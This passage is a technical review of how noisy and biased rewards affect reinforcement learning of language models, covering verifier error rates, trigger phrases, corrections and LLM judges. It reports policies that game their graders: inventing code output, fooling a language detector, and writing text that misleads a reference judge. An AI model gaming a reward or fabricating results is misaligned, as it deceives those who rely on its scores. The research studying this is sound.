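Random errors lowered Qwen's accuracy by at most 3.4 points. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of these errors as a delay, in which accuracy rises more slowly but ends up about as high. That description fits OLMo less well. When the checker rejected half of its correct answers, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps, and only a longer run could show whether it would catch up.

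Learnable false negatives did little damage because the policy could avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first almost no correct answer earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that misled the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, though later than with a perfect checker. A policy cannot avoid false negatives this way if the checker rejects every answer to a whole category of questions.

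Learnable false positives were the most harmful. When the checker accepted answers within a margin of the true value, almost every wrong answer was earning a reward by about step 50. The answers in a group then nearly always had equal rewards, which give no gradient, so accuracy stopped rising. Qwen's plateau of 69.2% is a smaller improvement than it appears, because the untrained model already scores 53.3% when it samples at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.

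The same pattern appeared with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with that word and still got most of the sums right. When the trigger was "python", it wrote code that was never run and made up the output.

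Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They compute every answer's advantage from perfect rewards, then average it over the answers that contain the trigger:

conditional advantage = (sum of true advantages of answers with the trigger) / (number of answers with the trigger)

Suppose one of four answers is correct. Its true advantage is +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.58. In this group, a trigger that appears only in two wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.58, while one that appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of +0.58.

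The trigger's initial frequency also matters, because training can only reinforce phrases the policy already writes. With four answers per problem, a phrase that occurs in 1% of answers appears in at least one answer for about 4% of problems, while one that occurs in 13% appears for about 43%. An instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python" trained as if the checker had no error.

The researchers tested both factors in about 60 training runs, each with a different three-word trigger phrase.

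| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers, but it was rare enough to disappear as the policy learned to solve the problems. The two phrases associated with correct answers spread and caused plateaus. All the phrases had initial frequencies between 5% and 15%, so these runs provide little evidence about much rarer triggers.

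A lower error rate can make the outcome worse. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but accuracy ended lower than with the full two-sided margin, especially for OLMo. This is probably because a one-sided margin rewards consistent over- or underestimation.

Occasional correct rewards help more with plateaus than with collapse. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using the checker on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but also learned to solve the problem.

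### How random errors scale the learning signal

Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at a false-positive rate FPR and rejects correct ones at a false-negative rate FNR. A correct answer then earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

If r is the true reward, 0 or 1, the average faulty reward is FPR + J × r, where FPR is the checker's false positive rate and J is its true positive rate minus FPR. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant FPR and leaves, on average, J times the difference between the true reward and its group mean. If the checker flips correct and wrong verdicts at the same rate e, then J = 1 − 2e. Flipping 10% of verdicts leaves 80% of the average signal, flipping half leaves none, and flipping more than half trains the policy toward wrong answers.

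Gupta and Joshi report a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues (2026) in which J sets the speed of learning. In the analysis, training succeeds when J is positive, stalls when it is zero and collapses when it is negative. Experiments on code showed the same direction of effect, but J did not fully determine the result. At J = 0.3, final scores were 16.0 when false negatives dominated and 14.6 when false positives did, compared with 20.8 for correct rewards.

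J measured before training also does not predict the effect of a learnable error. The phrase "reason step by" occurred in about an eighth of the initial answers, so J was about 0.85, yet accuracy fell to 2%. Random false positives at a rate of 50% give a lower J of 0.5, but both models finished with accuracy above 82%.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation complicates the scaling. The division doesn't cancel J exactly, because the checker returns individual 0s and 1s, and random flips don't shrink their spread. Hou (2026) argues in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* that J does cancel, because it multiplies both the differences between rewards and their spread, which would be true if the checker returned average rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) point out in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that normalizing each noisy group and then averaging gives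 a different result from normalizing the average rewards.

In a large group where half the answers are correct, flipping 10% of the rewards leaves their standard deviation at 0.5, and the average signal falls to 80% of its noise-free value. If only 10% of the answers are correct, the flips raise the share of accepted answers to 18% and the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.38, so the signal falls to about 63%.

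Hou also argues that Adam, an optimizer that scales each update by the recent size of the gradient, would remove any remaining scaling factor. But normalized noisy rewards produce gradients of about the usual size, so Adam has little to rescale. The noise reduces how much of each gradient points in the right direction.

### Flipping whole groups and flipping single answers

Plesner and colleagues tested whether it matters which verdicts change together. Their policies wrote 16 short Python programs per problem, each graded by the share of three unit tests it passed. The researchers flipped test results at a rate of 10% in four ways and drew new flips each time a problem came up. The table gives the best score on 90 validation problems, where 100 means every program passes every test.

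| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All results for all programs in the group | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test's results for all programs | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All results for one program | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| One result for one program | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Flips lowered performance by at most 1.4 points when the whole group shared them and by 3.0 to 4.6 points when they affected programs separately. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but the difference appeared with both policies.

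Whole-group flips also did little harm at higher rates, up to 30%. Averaged over two late checkpoints, Qwen's score was within 1 point of the noise-free result at every tested rate up to 20%, 2 points below it at 30%, and 8.4 points below it at 40%. The loss at 20% could be larger than 1 point, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Flipping a whole group turns every reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage and therefore the direction of that group's update. If groups are flipped at rate p, the average advantages are still (1 − 2p) times the correct ones. If every program in a group is correct, the flip gives them all a 0, so the rewards stay equal and the group doesn't change the policy.

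Flipping the rewards of individual programs creates false differences between equally good programs. In a group of 16 correct programs with a flip rate of 10%, at least one program is wrongly rejected 81% of the time. If exactly one is, its advantage is −3.9. Flipping the results of the three tests separately changes at least one result in over 99% of these groups. This may explain why separate flips did about as much damage as flipping all three results together, even though each separate flip changes the reward by only a third.

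Independent judge noise resembles the single-program flips because each rollout gets its own judge call. If the judge grades rubric criteria in separate calls, its noise resembles the flips of single test results. The small losses from whole-group flips therefore understate the harm from judge noise.

In the code experiments, a response without a code block always received −0.25, regardless of flipped results, so the policy could still learn to finish its answers in the right format. Even when half of all groups had flipped results, Qwen's best score averaged 59.9, compared with 48.7 before training.

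### Two judges that predicted test results

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with judges that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. They used two Qwen3 models as judges, both at temperature 0, and trained one Qwen3 8B policy with each.

| Source of reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 87.1 | 86.9 |
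| 4-billion-parameter judge | 70.4 | 65.2 |

With the small judge, the policy reached its best score by step 39 and then got worse, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Learnable false positives would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not identify a particular trick that the policy had learned. Both judges accepted over 90% of true passes, but failures made up a larger share of the results the small judge accepted.

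The comparison can't separate the effect of false positives from other possible causes. Each judge graded a different policy's programs, and a policy that writes more failing programs gives its judge more chances to accept one. The larger judge probably differs in other ways too. Still, at temperature 0 most of a judge's errors would recur on a second call, so repeating the calls would have helped the weaker policy little.

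### Why studies disagree about random error

Studies that randomly flip rewards report results ranging from no loss to complete failure. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring losses in points, even though the policies had very different amounts to learn. The table therefore gives the share of the improvement from correct rewards that remained when the rewards contained errors.

| Study and policy | Error | J | Improvement kept |
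|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 50% of correct answers rejected | 0.5 | 98% |
| Egashira and colleagues, OLMo3-7B | 50% of correct answers rejected | 0.5 | 83% |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 10% of single programs flipped | 0.8 | 91% |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 30% of whole groups flipped | 0.4 | 95% |
| Hou, OLMo-2 1B | 10% of single answers flipped | 0.8 | 91% and 106% |
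| Hou, OLMo-2 1B | 30% of single answers flipped | 0.4 | 61% and 83% |
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 40% of whole questions flipped | 0.2 | 95% |

Hou trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with two runs at each flip rate. He concludes that 10% flips do no measurable harm, whereas the 10% single-program flips in the code experiments appear harmful. By this measure the two results are close, and the 106% figure can only reflect chance differences between runs.

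The last row comes from Gupta and Joshi's survey, which reports that Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards of all answers to a question together. The policy still reached 72.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Flips of this kind did the least harm in the code experiments, so the result doesn't show that a policy could tolerate 40% independent errors.

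A delay in learning looks like a permanent loss if the run stops early. Hou compared the 30% runs after only 60 steps. If flips slow learning in proportion to J, those steps were worth about 24 steps with correct rewards. The policies in the code experiments had more time to catch up, since they trained for about 260 steps and saw each problem more than 30 times. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare GRPO with an alternative in *VIMPO* and report that both methods did worse with 25% flips. But their final scores for noisy rewards come from 200-step runs and those for correct rewards from full-length runs, so the difference includes the effect of shorter training.

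A penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually called a KL penalty, can make the loss permanent. With random errors, training maximizes J times the true reward minus the penalty. Dividing both terms by J shows that this is equivalent to training on correct rewards with a penalty 1/J times as strong. Kang and colleagues give a formula for the best policy under such a penalty. It multiplies each option's reference probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the penalty's strength, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

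Suppose the reference model is right 20% of the time, the KL coefficient β is 0.25, and each whole answer is treated as one option. The best policy is then right 93% of the time with correct rewards but only 55% of the time at J = 0.4, however long training lasts. With β = 0.04, it is right over 99% of the time in both cases. A KL penalty therefore explains a large drop in accuracy only when it is strong relative to the reward. Plesner and colleagues used no KL penalty.

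El Mansouri and colleagues (2025) found the largest losses from independent flips, between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri's team trained for a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty and without GRPO's clipping rule. In a short test, restoring the clipping raised accuracy under noisy rewards by about 6 points. Some of the losses El Mansouri's team found may be unrelated to noise, since in Hou's experiments with correct rewards, training on slightly outdated answers without clipping lowered scores by 3.5 to 6.3 points, and clipping removed the loss.

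Tolerance to reward noise also depends on the policy. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, although J was still 0.4. Qwen models may tolerate noise unusually well on familiar benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, while correct rewards improved it by 29.1. The same model could complete over half of the benchmark's problems from the first 60% of their text, so it had probably seen them. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

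### Noise costs more when picking one answer

A judge that is noisy enough to pick poor answers may still train a good policy. Hou used the same faulty graders to choose the best of 32 answers from the untrained model. A perfect grader chose a correct answer on 77.2% of questions, and a grader with 10% of its grades flipped did so on 53.1%. The noisy grader kept 57% of the perfect grader's improvement over a randomly chosen answer, compared with 91% and 106% in training.

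On average, about 25 of the 32 answers are wrong, so a grader that flips 10% of its verdicts accepts two or three wrong answers per question, and one of them can be selected. But training averages the errors over many answers and steps. Like ties, this is a reason averaging judge scores may help less in training than it did on RewardBench 2.

Most of the improvement in accuracy disappeared when the grader checked only the answer's format. The policy earned the reward on 97% of its answers, but the two runs kept only 30% and 16% of the improvement.

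### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows both error rates, a simple formula can undo their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call it the backward correction:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

With a false positive rate (FPR) of 10% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 20%, J = 1 − FPR − FNR = 0.7. An accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. A correct answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.

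GRPO's normalization would cancel this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages with or without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected value instead of the normalized advantage.

The forward correction needs only the FNR. It gives accepted answers a weight equal to the FNR and rejected answers a weight of FNR − 1, or +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Correct answers then average 0 and wrong answers average −0.7. Making wrong answers less likely raises the relative probability of correct ones, so the average update has the right direction. This method is also less sensitive to a poor estimate of the error rates because it doesn't divide by J.

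Cai and colleagues tested the corrections on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 5% or 45%, depending partly on the answer's format. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 20.3% before training. It fell to 17.6% after training without a correction, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

This gain is surprisingly large, because neither correction identifies which verdicts are wrong. Both give one fixed value to every accepted answer and another to every rejected one, which is much like changing the baseline and the learning rate. The corrected runs also skipped GRPO's reward normalization, which may explain some of the gain.

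Improvements were smaller with the natural errors of a rule-based mathematics checker. The team estimated the checker's false negative rate during training by using a small language model to recheck some rejected answers. The forward correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four policies, compared with using the checker alone.

Knowing the error rates doesn't help when errors depend on the content of the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the answer key contained the model's typical mistakes. They also found no test of either correction against a false positive that the policy could learn to trigger.

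### From flipped verdicts to noisy scores

For random flips, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) connects these experiments to judges that give graded scores. If a share q of the answers is correct, their expected rewards have a standard deviation of J√(q(1 − q)), and flips at rate e add noise with an average variance of e(1 − e). This gives

SNR = (1 − 2e) × √(q(1 − q)) / √(e(1 − e))

| Flip rate | J | SNR if 50% are correct | SNR if 10% are correct |
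|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 2.06 | 1.24 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

By this measure, the running example (SNR 1.29) is about as noisy as 10% flips in a group where half the answers are correct. Yagubyan's closely matched pairs (SNR about 0.4) are roughly as noisy as 30% flips.

The conversion is rough because equal SNR doesn't imply equal harm. A flip moves a reward across the whole scale, even for an answer that is clearly right or wrong. Noise in a graded score usually moves it by a point or so and mostly changes the order of answers that are similar in quality, where a mistake does less harm. Random flips also pull the expected rewards of correct and wrong answers closer together, while zero-mean noise leaves expected scores unchanged.

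A flip rate that is the same for every answer is also unrealistic for a judge. If a judge accepts some kinds of wrong answer more often than others, the policy can learn to produce those kinds, even if each verdict is partly random. Egashira and colleagues tested this by making their triggers work only some of the time. When "python" earned a false reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the trigger and training was almost normal, probably because relying on the trigger alone would earn an average reward of only 0.5, whereas correct arithmetic earns 1.

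Majority voting magnifies errors that a judge makes in most of its calls, which could make them more dangerous. If a judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer in 80% of calls, a majority vote over 11 calls accepts it 99% of the time, close to the rate at which "python" caused collapse. If the reward were instead the share of calls that accept the answer, the average reward would stay at 0.8.

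## Policies trained on real judges: what they learn from the judge's bias

A real judge's errors mix bias and noise in unknown proportions, unlike the errors researchers inject into a reward, which they choose in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as training that raises the average bias in a judge's scores. Three other studies from 2026 trained policies on real judges, then checked the results with an answer key or a stronger judge.

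### Why a small consistent error outgrows a large random one

Suppose a judge scores answers that open with a compliment 0.2 points too high, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. If two answers are equally good but only one opens with a compliment, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.41 points, so the answer with the compliment scores higher only 56% of the time.

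Over N such comparisons, the bias adds up to 0.2 × N points in favor of compliments. The noise typically adds up to only about 1.41 × √N points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. After 50 comparisons, both are about 10 points. After 5,000, the bias is 1,000 points and the noise is about 100.

Real differences in quality add up in the same way as the judge's bias, and the update doesn't separate the two. If the bias added 0.2 points for compliments and the compliments made answers 0.1 points worse, they would still raise the score by a net 0.1 points, and the policy would learn to write them.

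The argument holds only if the error recurs across many answers. If a judge overrates one particular sentence, the error affects training only when the policy writes that sentence again.

### A trivia task with an answer key

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested which errors recur in this way. In 814 training runs, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B policies answered short trivia questions from memory or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering raised the expected reward only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Each run used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, with about 750 others for testing.

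Some runs used an answer key to grade answers, and others used judges that did not have the key. To compute the reward, a judge was asked whether an answer was correct, and the answer passed if the judge's probability of "yes" exceeded a threshold. Reading this probability directly adds no sampling noise, so repeated calls could not have improved these rewards.

At the usual threshold of 50%, the main judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted about half of Llama's wrong answers, and Llama almost never learned to say "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold. The table shows the results for Llama on one of the three question sets. The true reward gives 100 for a correct answer and 50 for "I don't know". Llama scored 80.7 before training.

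| Grader | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | Known former-state capitals refused | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 11% | 10% | 2% | 83.7 |
| Judge, usual threshold | 18% | 1% | 0% | 81.7 |
| Judge, accepts as many answers as the key | 6% | 26% | 42% | 81.0 |
| Judge, accepts 50% of answers | 2% | 48% | 88% | 74.3 |
| Judge, accepts 35% of answers | under 1% | 61% | 98% | 69.0 |

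Compared with the usual threshold, the policy in the third row gives a third as many wrong answers and loses less than a point of true reward. But it also refuses to name 42% of the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that it could name before training. That figure is an average over five runs, which ranged from 10% to 68%.

### Twelve verdicts that removed a category

The training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly. At the strictest threshold, the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. It usually scored the right answer near the top of its range, but not high enough to pass. For the Roman Republic, it gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being correct, but the threshold was about 98%.

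After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known before, although none of them had appeared in training. It refused to name only 1% of present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused, so it still had the knowledge.

The advantage formula explains why a policy learns to refuse when the judge rejects its answers. Suppose seven of eight rollouts name the correct capital and one says "I don't know". The refusal gets the lowest reward and an advantage of −2.65 if the judge accepts the capital, but the highest reward and an advantage of +2.65 if the judge rejects it. The judge's verdict on a given answer never changes, so if it rejects the capital, every update on that question favors refusing, and each question appears about five times in a run. Questions about former states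 also resemble one another, which lets the refusals spread to new questions.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of another strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers. Llama refused 31% of the new former-state capitals when none of the 12 were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all 12 were. In a version as lenient as the answer key, refusals rose from 5% to 90%.

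The policy's error was also more extreme than the judge's. Depending on the judge, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the capitals of former states that its strict judge would have accepted. It rarely refused present-day capitals, even those that its judge would have rejected.

### Consistent errors that did not spread

Yue and Vance built other graders to find out which errors carry over to new questions. Some of the graders' errors followed a hash, a formula that picks answers or questions without any recognizable pattern. The table gives each error's effect on new questions as a share of its effect on training questions.

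| Error | Share that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts a fixed set of wrong answers, picked by a hash | 1% |
| Rejects as many questions as a judge did, but picked by a hash | about zero |
| Accepts wrong answers that only one judge accepts | 9% |
| A strict judge's own rejections of correct answers | 17–27% |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejects mostly certain types of question | 77–87% |

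Because a hash picked the errors, the same answer got the same verdict every time. The policy memorized these errors for individual training questions, but learned no pattern it could apply to new ones. Bias in the sense of a repeatable error therefore changes a policy's general behavior only if the error follows something the policy can recognize, such as the length of an answer or the type of question.

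A judge's ability to identify correct answers to individual questions hardly carried over to new questions either. Training with graders that could identify correct answers, including the answer key and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, corrected only about one more answer per 100 new questions than training with a grader that could not.

In the closest test of noise against bias, Yue and Vance trained policies with an answer key that rejected correct answers at random, with a new draw for every rollout. They compared these policies with judge-trained policies that refused about as many questions overall. Random rejections removed 50% of the former-state capitals for Llama and 19% for Qwen, while strict judges removed 89% to 98% for Llama and 53% to 82% for Qwen.

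Random rejections lower the average reward for correct answers, so they are not zero-mean noise. If a grader rejects 60% of correct answers, a correct answer receives 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 for refusing. The best policy is then to refuse everything, and 17 of the 91 runs with random rejections ended close to that. The comparison shows that the judge's pattern of rejections determines which questions the policy refuses, but it doesn't measure the harm from ordinary judge noise.

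Overall statistics did not reveal the lost category of questions. Across all three question sets, policies trained on strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, close to the 26.6 withheld by policies trained with random rejections. Yue and Vance recommend checking the judge's rejections by question type before training and the policy's refusals by question type afterwards.

The experiments covered only short factual answers. In a preliminary check with open-ended requests, the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so it is unknown whether the same effect occurs with such requests.

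### Why a jury kept the effect

A jury of five judges, deciding by majority vote, separated right answers from wrong ones better than its individual members did. But at the strictest setting it rejected 11 of the 12 former-state answers for Qwen and 10 for Llama. After training, Qwen refused to name 85% of the capitals it had previously named correctly, and Llama refused to name 95%.

The judges made the same error, so adding votes could not remove it. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three other judges also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases.

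Strictness also contributed. About 83% of Llama's answers were correct, so a judge or jury that accepts only 35% of all answers must reject at least 58% of the correct ones (1 − 0.35/0.83). The scores only determine which correct answers are rejected, and the judges scored capitals of former states lower than present-day capitals.

A jury might still help by making a lower threshold practical. Yue and Vance loosened the jury until it accepted as many wrong answers as single judges do when they accept half of all answers. The loosened jury rejected two of the 12 former-state answers for Qwen and four for Llama, while the single judges rejected four to eight. Yue and Vance did not train a policy with this jury.

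*Judging the Judges* (2026) acknowledges the same limit. Its method combines judges that score answers against rubrics, which reduces biases specific to one judge but not those the judges share. It also discards the rollouts on which the judges disagree most, which could remove cases where only one judge noticed a safety problem.

Changing the source of the reward worked better than adding judges. At its usual threshold, a judge that saw the reference answer caused no loss on questions about former-state capitals. Yue and Vance also tried a reward without a judge, which accepted an answer if at least 20 of the untrained policy's 32 samples agreed on it. Policies trained with this reward refused 9% to 11% of the former-state capital questions and earned almost the same true reward as those trained with the answer key.

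### When training reward and reference score parted

Most open-ended tasks have no answer key, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. Liu and colleagues then trained three policies against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps and used the reference judge to score the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

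Most policies trained with judges that did not reason eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. This happened with judges of every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall. Plesner and colleagues saw a similar divergence between scores with their small judge.

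Liu and colleagues used probability-weighted scores, which have no sampling noise when a judge writes only a score. Noise therefore can't explain the split; the policies were exploiting errors in the judge's expected scores.

Policies trained on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored much higher with the reference judge. They improved slowly until about step 700 to 1,000, then much faster. But when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, they found that it consistently produced text that misled the reference judge instead of doing what the user asked. The training reward and the reference score still agreed with each other, but neither tracked quality any longer. The same policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against a Gemini model on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

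The small reasoning judges had first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. They may have picked up some of its weaknesses this way, which would explain why outputs that exploited the small judges also exploited the reference judge. Policies trained on judges that learned to reason without this imitation received low scores from the reference judge.

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on fixed answers poorly predicted the outcome. The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

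| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Policies' final reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | low |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, about 40 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | low |
| 8B, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 86.0 | mixed |
| 8B, about 980 tokens of reasoning | 89.3 | high |

The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet policies learned to exploit it. Agreement is measured only on the kinds of answer in a fixed test set, which may not include the overrated answers that training moves the policy toward.

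The reasoning judges were also noisier, because their reasoning was sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and differed from call to call. But reasoning changed the judges' biases too, so the comparison doesn't show that noise protects a policy.

### Did the more repeatable judge train the better policy?

The way a judge is asked for a verdict also affects how repeatable its verdicts are. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of asking. They used GRPO to train two small Qwen policies on medical and scientific questions that each had their own grading criteria. Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B served as the judge during training, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B graded the finished policies on four test sets.

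In the default method, the judge writes a critique of the answer and then a true-or-false verdict, with a separate call for each criterion. Each of the other methods changes one part of this procedure. To measure repeatability, Zhang and colleagues judged the same answers five times and compared every pair of calls. The table shows policy scores averaged over all 16 combinations of policy, judge and test set.

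| Judging method | Average policy score | Beat the default | Repeat agreement | Tied rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34.6 | – | – | – |
| Scores from 0 to 10 | 35.4 | 10 of 16 | higher in 7 of 8 settings | fewer in all 8 |
| Verdict without a critique | 35.0 | 8 of 16 | highest of the three critique methods | more in 6 of 8 |
| Verdict, then critique | 35.6 | 12 of 16 | below verdict without a critique | more in 6 of 8 |
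| All criteria in one call | 33.9 | 6 of 16 | lower in 7 of 8 | more in 7 of 8 |

Of the three critique methods, asking for a verdict without a critique gave the most repeatable verdicts, but the resulting policies scored slightly lower than those trained with a critique after the verdict. A critique written after the verdict can't influence it, because the model generates text in order. The difference must come from the instructions, perhaps because asking the judge to justify its verdict changes the verdict it gives.

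In the other two comparisons, the more repeatable setup did train the better policy. Scores from 0 to 10 were more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts and trained better policies, while putting all the criteria in one call did worse on both. But the repeatability measure favors numeric scores, because it counts a small change as near agreement. A judge that switches evenly between 4 and 6 has an average agreement of 90%, while one that switches evenly between true and false has an average agreement of 50%.

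Accuracy was no more reliable as a predictor of policy improvement. Zhang and colleagues measured it against the combined verdicts of three stronger models. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, switching to numeric scores lowered accuracy in all four settings but improved the policy in seven of eight comparisons. With the smaller judge, the switch raised accuracy in three of four settings but improved the policy in only three of eight comparisons.

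The share of tied rewards was not consistently related to the results either. In one medical setting, removing the critique raised the share of tied pairs from 35% to 69%, and 39% of groups had no differences in reward. The policy trained without the critique still scored slightly higher on both medical test sets.

Only one measure matched the average policy scores in all three comparisons. It measures how little the verdicts change when the instructions ask the judge to be stricter or more lenient, so it tests for errors that repeating the same prompt cannot reveal. Three comparisons are too few to show that it predicts policy scores, and the same preference for numeric scores affects it.

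The differences between policies are also small. The averages in the table span less than 2 points, and repeated runs of a single setting sometimes varied by more than that. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, trained once per method, giving the verdict before the critique led to the lowest average of the three critique methods. Repeatability alone probably did not determine which judge trained the better policy.

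### Can averaging speed up the learning of a bias?

If consistent errors cause the lasting damage, removing noise might make the policy worse by letting it learn biases that the noise had hidden. In the compliment example, the bias becomes as large as the noise after 50 comparisons with one call per answer, but after only about six with eight calls per answer.

Noise makes the bias hard to see in a few comparisons, but it doesn't weaken the average update. Without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, the expected push toward compliments is 0.2 points per comparison, however many judge calls are averaged. Averaging makes separate runs more alike, so fewer short runs would miss the bias by luck or learn it unusually fast.

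The division changes this result, because noise inflates the divisor. Suppose half the answers in a large group contain a compliment, which again earns an extra 0.2 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. The following calculation, which is not from any of the studies, gives the typical gap in advantage that the compliment creates.

| Judge calls per answer | Quality varies by 1 point (standard deviation) | All answers equally good |
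|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 2.00 |

When the answers differ in quality, eight calls to the judge strengthen both the push toward compliments and the push toward better answers by about a third. The policy therefore learns both faster, and the balance between them stays the same.

When all the answers are equally good, compliments are the only consistent difference between them. Averaging eight calls makes the push toward compliments 2.7 times as strong as with one call, and averaging unlimited calls makes it ten times as strong, because the division scales even a tiny remaining difference up to full size. Averaging can therefore speed up learning of a small bias more than real improvement, particularly if many prompts produce answers of nearly equal quality. This effect disappears without the division.

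Hard cutoffs can also enlarge a bias, as majority voting does. Yue and Vance's threshold turned a probability of 96% into a reward of 0.

None of the three studies isolates the effect of averaging. Zhang and colleagues' methods change noise, bias and ties together, Yue and Vance's judges have no sampling noise, and Liu and colleagues did not vary the number of judge calls. Wang and colleagues did compare one vote with eight, and the gains on tests with answer keys suggest that voting helped the policies overall. But those gains don't show whether a bias also spread faster. To find out, researchers would have to train the same policy with one call and with several calls to the same judge, and measure both its true quality and a known bias throughout training.
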